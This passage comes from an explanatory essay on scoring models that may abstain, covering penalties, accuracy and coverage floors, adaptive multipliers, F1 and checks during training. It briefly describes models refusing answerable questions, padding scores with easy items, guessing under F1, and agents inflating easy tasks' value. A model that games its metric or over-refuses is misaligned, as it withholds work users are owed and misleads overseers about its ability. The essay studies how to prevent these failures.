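| Penalty of 9 per wrong answer | 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 99% | 9 |
| Most right answers, with accuracy of at least 85% | 70 | 59.8 | 10.2 | 85.4% | 0.25 |
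| Highest accuracy, with at least 50 answered | 50 | 43.8 | 6.2 | 87.6% | 4 |
| F1, with recall over all 100 | 70 | 59.8 | 10.2 | 85.4% | 0.54 |

Three of the objectives lead to the same 70 answers here, but they can treat other questions differently. If the model had a 40% chance of answering one more question correctly, it would attempt that question under F1 but decline it under a penalty of 1.

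### A fixed denominator

To fix the denominator, someone other than the agent has to list the items that count before the agent starts. The examiner does this for an exam, and the team that assigns the bugs could do it for a repair agent. Nobody has to estimate the harm of an error, but the implied penalty for one is zero, so the model also answers the 30 hard questions, getting 6 right and 24 wrong. A zero penalty is acceptable where a failed attempt does little more harm than no attempt, for example when reliable tests reject bad code automatically.

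### A fixed charge

To set a charge, the designer has to know how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. The people harmed by the errors are usually the best judges of this. Like the cost of capital in residual income, the charge shouldn't depend on the agent's own record. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that a charge is hard to set when errors and abstentions have different units. For instance, a missed diagnosis harms a patient's health, while an unnecessary referral takes up a doctor's time.

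A rough estimate of the penalty is often good enough, since any value between 0.25 and 4 leads to the same 70 answers. An estimate on the wrong side of either limit can lower the score a lot. If a wrong answer should lose 9 points and the designer sets the penalty at 1, the model's true score is −32 instead of 18. If it should lose 1 point and the designer sets the penalty at 9, the true score is 19.6 instead of 49.6.

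The same penalty can also affect two models very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a reward for abstaining that varied between runs.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Abstentions, Granite-3.3-2B | Abstentions, Qwen-3-4B |
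|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite was the weaker model, with 47% right before training against Qwen's 68%, so abstaining was more often its better option. At a reward of 0.3, abstaining on everything earns 30 points per 100 questions. The Granite model trained with a reward of 0 would have earned about 32 under the same scoring, a difference that means little on a test set of only around 100 questions. If 0.3 is the right value for an abstention, Granite's abstentions lose almost nothing and the developer needs a better model. If the developer copied 0.3 from the Qwen run because it worked there, that reward is wrong.

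### Minimum accuracy and minimum coverage

A designer who can't set a penalty for errors may still know what quality or output is acceptable. A clinic might require a screening tool to be right in at least 85% of the cases it decides. A help desk with enough staff for half of its questions needs the tool to answer the other half. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a cap on abstentions for cases like the help desk's, where nobody can set a precise penalty for an abstention but only a limited number of declined items can be handled.

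Franc and colleagues proved that a charge, an accuracy floor and a coverage floor all lead to the same kind of policy. The model answers when its expected loss is below a threshold and declines when it is above. Exactly at the threshold, it may have to answer with some fixed probability. With the 85% floor, answering 70 questions gives 59.8 right answers, 0.3 more than the floor requires. The model can use that margin to attempt one hard question with 46% probability, but the table leaves out this extra attempt. With the floor of 50 answers, the model answers the 20 easiest questions and 30 of the next 50.

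Both floors can make a model stop at the minimum. Under the coverage floor, the model declines 20 questions that it has an 80% chance of answering correctly. Under an accuracy floor, it guesses until its accuracy falls to the minimum. If the clinic accepted 80% accuracy instead of 85%, the model would also answer six of the hard questions and get about five of them wrong.

An accuracy floor also leaves room for padding, because accuracy is still measured only over the questions the model attempts. If the test gained 80 more questions that the model answers with 99% accuracy, the model could guess at 17 of the hard ones and still meet the 85% floor. A coverage floor can force the model to guess when the questions get harder. If the 50 middle questions became as hard as the last 30, the model would have to guess 30 times to reach the required 50 answers, and its accuracy would fall to about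 52%.

A designer can add a direct reward for coverage, so that the model still has an incentive to raise coverage after it meets the coverage floor. *AP-GRPO* (2026), a training method for reconstructing impaired speech, does this with a measure called anchor coverage.

### How a constraint becomes a charge

A *Lagrange multiplier* converts a constraint into a charge for breaking it. An accuracy of at least 85% means that

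0.15 × right − 0.85 × wrong ≥ 0.

The designer multiplies the left-hand side by a number *λ*, the multiplier, and adds it to the objective. The model then maximises

right + *λ*(0.15 × right − 0.85 × wrong).

A question with probability *p* of a right answer contributes *p* + *λ*(*p* − 0.85) on average. When *λ* is 0, every question contributes a positive amount, so the model answers all 100 and breaks the constraint. As *λ* rises, the contribution of a hard question, 0.2 − 0.65*λ*, falls, reaching zero when *λ* is about 0.31. Just above that value, the model answers 70 questions and meets the constraint. At *λ* = 0.31, a right answer counts for about 1.05 and a wrong one for about −0.26. Dividing 0.26 by 1.05 gives the implied penalty of 0.25 in the table.

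This conversion is a useful check on a floor chosen because it is a round number. Raising the accuracy floor by just five points, from 85% to 90%, would raise the implied penalty from 0.25 to 4. The model would then answer only 38 questions, with 34.2 right and 3.8 wrong, giving up 25.6 right answers to avoid 6.4 wrong ones. For a designer who thinks an error does about as much harm as a right answer does good, 85% is too loose and 90% is too strict.

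The multiplier on a coverage floor acts as a bonus for each attempt. By Dinkelbach's theorem, maximising accuracy subject to the floor of 50 answers puts a penalty of 0.876 on each attempt, which alone would rule out questions the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly. The multiplier offsets 0.076 of that penalty, leaving 0.80. This equals the expected reward from answering one of these questions, so the model can answer as many of them as the floor requires.

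### Adjusting the multiplier during training

The right multiplier depends on what the model can do, which changes during training. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore updates it as training proceeds. After each step, the program measures how often the model breaks the rule and applies

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (measured rate − allowed rate),

with a minimum of zero. The number *η* sets how fast *λ* changes. The charge rises while the model exceeds the allowed rate and falls once it is below.

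*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to GRPO. In a simple grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while keeping its rates of lava contact and low battery to 1% each. As the multipliers adjusted, both rates rose towards their limits, so the agent used up the risk it was allowed.

They also trained models on school mathematics, mainly rewarding short answers, with floors on correctness and formatting. Without the floor on correctness, the perverse optimum would be a very short wrong answer. With both floors, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 257 tokens per answer and got 88.7% right. Under GDPO, a competing method for combining several rewards, it averaged 127 tokens and got 76.8% right.

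*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) sets limits on two rates in a model that reads images and text: the share of harmful requests it helps with and the share of harmless requests it refuses. The model can't change either denominator, since the training data determine which requests are harmful. The table shows the results as Han tightened the harm limit and kept the refusal limit at 10%. A separate language model judged the answers to about 1,000 harmful test prompts and 100 harmless ones.

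| Harm limit in training | Harmful answers on test prompts | Refusals of harmless requests | Harm multiplier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 4% | 0 |
| 20% | 12.0% | 2% | 0 |
| 10% | 7.6% | 3% | 1.42 |
| 5% | 6.5% | 3% | 3.78 |

The 20% limit made no difference, because the model soon met it and the multiplier returned to zero. The model hadn't reached the 5% limit when training ended after 80 steps, and the multiplier was still rising. Over three runs, the 10% limit reduced harmful answers from 11.0% to 7.5% on average, but in one run the drop was only from 10.0% to 9.8%.

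A designer could use a fixed harm multiplier instead, but would have to know which value to choose. Han tried a fixed multiplier of 2, about the highest value in the adaptive run with the 10% limit, and got 8.1% harmful answers. A fixed multiplier of 1.42, the value at the end of that run, gave 12.0%, about the same as no limit. A designer could have found the useful value only by watching the multiplier during the adaptive run.

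*CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive penalties for a model that answers from an image and a text passage, which may disagree. The model should abstain only if both sources are wrong. One multiplier set the penalty for answering when both were wrong, and another set the penalty for abstaining when at least one was right. With the multipliers fixed at 1.5 and 0.5, the model abstained on 42.0% of questions in a separate test of conflicting sources, compared with 1.1% under the adaptive version. On the main test, the model with fixed penalties also gave more answers that neither source supported (19.6% against 7.3% of questions with conflicting sources), so it wasn't simply more cautious. Jiang and colleagues tried only one untuned pair of fixed penalties, and a better pair might have closed much of the gap.

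### When the multiplier has the wrong effect

The update rule needs an accurate measurement of the rate. Han's second scoring model overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the measured rate could meet the 10% limit only if the true rate were −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, to about 3, and pushed the model to refuse less when it was refusing only about 2% of harmless requests. Correcting the scores with a few hundred labelled answers removed almost all of the bias.

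GRPO's normalisation can cancel the multiplier *λ*, as it can cancel a penalty for wrong answers. If *p* is the estimated probability that an answer is harmful, the reward on a harmful request is 1 − (1 + *λ*)*p*. Within a group, the differences in reward and their standard deviation are both proportional to 1 + *λ*, so dividing one by the other removes *λ*. In Han's runs with this normalisation, the multiplier rose as high as 4.7, but the model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% without any limit.

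Girgis and colleagues avoid the problem by normalising the reward and each constraint separately before combining them. With that change and the corrected scores, Han's model gave harmful answers to 4.8% of the prompts.

Neither correction guarantees that the model will stay within its limits in use. In a driving simulator, Girgis and colleagues set a target of 99% for staying on the drivable part of the road, but compliance in realistic test scenes reached only 92.8% after training, up from 78.9%.

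### F1 as a ratio

F1 seems to avoid the choice of a charge or a floor. If the model answers *n* questions and gets *R* right, its precision is *R*/*n* and its recall is *R*/100. Their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2*R*/(*n* + 100).

F1 is also a ratio, but the fixed 100 in its denominator keeps the model from shrinking that denominator to almost nothing, just as the idle buildings kept the division manager from doing so. F1 is 0.33 if the model answers 20 questions, 0.58 if it answers 50, 0.70 if it answers 70 and 0.66 if it answers all 100.

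Answering one more question, with probability *p* of being right, adds an expected 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. By the averaging rule, this raises the expected score only if 2*p* exceeds the current F1. The best policy therefore answers when its confidence is above half the best achievable F1, which is 35% in the example. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this rule for binary classifiers. Since F1 is at most 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%, so F1 is unsuitable where a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

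The weight on errors is implicit in the F1 formula. If *F* is the best achievable F1, the penalty for a wrong answer is *F*/(2 − *F*), or 0.54 here. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) proposed this quantity, *F*\*, as a version of F1 that is easier to interpret, because it equals the share of relevant classifications that are correct.

The implied penalty is lowest for the weakest models. If a model has a 20% chance of being right on every question, the implied penalty is only 0.11, so its best policy under F1 is to answer all 100 questions and get 80 wrong. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier that can't distinguish between items gets its best F1 by accepting everything. They found a similar problem in a system that tags medical articles from a set of 26,853 labels. Maximising F1 averaged over labels leads the system to assign a rare label often when it has no useful information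 about that label.

The best choice on one item also depends on the other items in its batch, which isn't true under a fixed charge. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. The best policy accepts it if it is the most promising item in its batch, but rejects it in a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, summarised SimpleQA results with F1 but warned that it encourages guessing. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o had the higher F1, 38.4 against 35.0. To avoid the problem with F1, they suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, although the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. Any penalty above about 0.38 would put Claude ahead of GPT-4o, and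 at a penalty of 9, none of the eight models they tested would have scored above zero.

F-beta, a weighted version of the score, lets the designer set the balance between precision and recall through a number *β*. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) explains that this weight has to come from outside considerations, but Powers (2015) notes in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* that people commonly weight the two equally. In the example, the best policy answers 70 questions when *β* is 0.22 and 20 when it is 0.21. A fixed penalty has a similar switching point at 4, but a designer can judge whether an error is four times as bad as a right answer is good. It is much harder to judge whether *β* should be 0.21 or 0.22.

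F1 still works well when someone has a complete list of the correct items and both omissions and extras matter, as in the chemistry experiment by Dariani and colleagues. Whoever writes the list has to know every correct item, which is rarely possible for an open question such as a request for a biography.

### Tasks of unequal value

All of these objectives count each task equally, but one task may matter far more than another. Weighting each task by its value doesn't help if the weights go into a rate over attempted tasks, because each task's value then appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

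In this version of the example, the agent has again completed 9 tasks out of 10. It has a 60% chance of completing the eleventh, which is worth ten times as much as each of the others.

| Measure | Decline the eleventh task | Attempt it |
|---|---|---|
| Value completed / value attempted | 9/10 = 90% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Value completed / value assigned | 9/20 = 45% | 15/20 = 75% |

Attempting the task lowers the weighted rate over attempted tasks more than it lowered the unweighted rate. The weighted rate would fall however valuable the task was, by the averaging rule. If the denominator is instead the value of all assigned tasks, the agent gains by attempting it.

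A charge can also vary from task to task. If success is worth *v* and failure costs *L*, attempting the task is worthwhile when

*p* > *L*/(*v* + *L*).

At a penalty of 1, the model in the 100-question example declines a question it has a 20% chance of getting right. If a right answer to that question were worth 10 points, the threshold for answering would fall to about 9% and the model should try. Franc and colleagues' result covers such cases because their threshold applies to expected loss, which can differ between kinds of error.

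The people who need the work done should set each task's value before the agent starts. If the agent can influence how tasks are valued, it can raise its score by making easy tasks look important. Giving trivial tasks a value of zero removes the benefit of adding them.

### Checks during a training run

Developers should log right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a rate can improve while the number of right answers falls. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 increased Granite's accuracy on attempted questions from 49% to about 71%, but reduced its right answers from 49 to 15 per 100 questions. A difference between rates can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues measure bias as the share of answers that follow the image minus the share that follow the text, and they warn that a model can get a bias near zero by rarely following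 either.

When the penalty is adaptive, the log should include its multiplier. If the multiplier keeps rising while people or an independent judge find the model within its limit, the scoring model is probably biased.

Total coverage doesn't show which questions the model declines. In the 100-question example, a model that answers the 70 easiest questions gets 59.8 right. A model that answers a random 70% of each group has the same coverage but gets 46.1 right. Developers can sort the training questions into groups by the original model's success rate and track coverage in each group. Keeping the groups fixed during training prevents a question from moving into the hard group just because the model stopped answering it.

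Coverage by difficulty still doesn't show whether the model could have answered the questions it declined. Developers can test this by requiring an answer to each question in a random sample of those declined. Che and colleagues did so and found that a model which refused nearly everything could still answer correctly. A less direct test is to repeat the declined questions. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with logic puzzles, using a model trained with a penalty of 1, and its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model could therefore solve at least two thirds of the declined puzzles on a later try.

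The results of forced attempts also need sorting by difficulty. Suppose the penalty is 1, so the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, but it declines all 30 hard questions and 20 of the middle ones. If forced to answer, it would get 80% of those middle questions right and 20% of the hard ones, so it is too cautious on the middle questions. An evaluator who looked only at the combined figure of 44% would miss this, because 44% is below the threshold. If the tasks have side effects, such as sending messages or changing files, the forced attempts should run in an isolated copy of the system.

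Forcing the model to answer questions it declined may understate what it could have learned. Franc and colleagues note that under an accuracy or coverage floor, answers to declined questions can be arbitrary because they don't affect the score. Developers can run the original model on the same sample. If it gets many more questions right, the trained model has lost ability as well as coverage.
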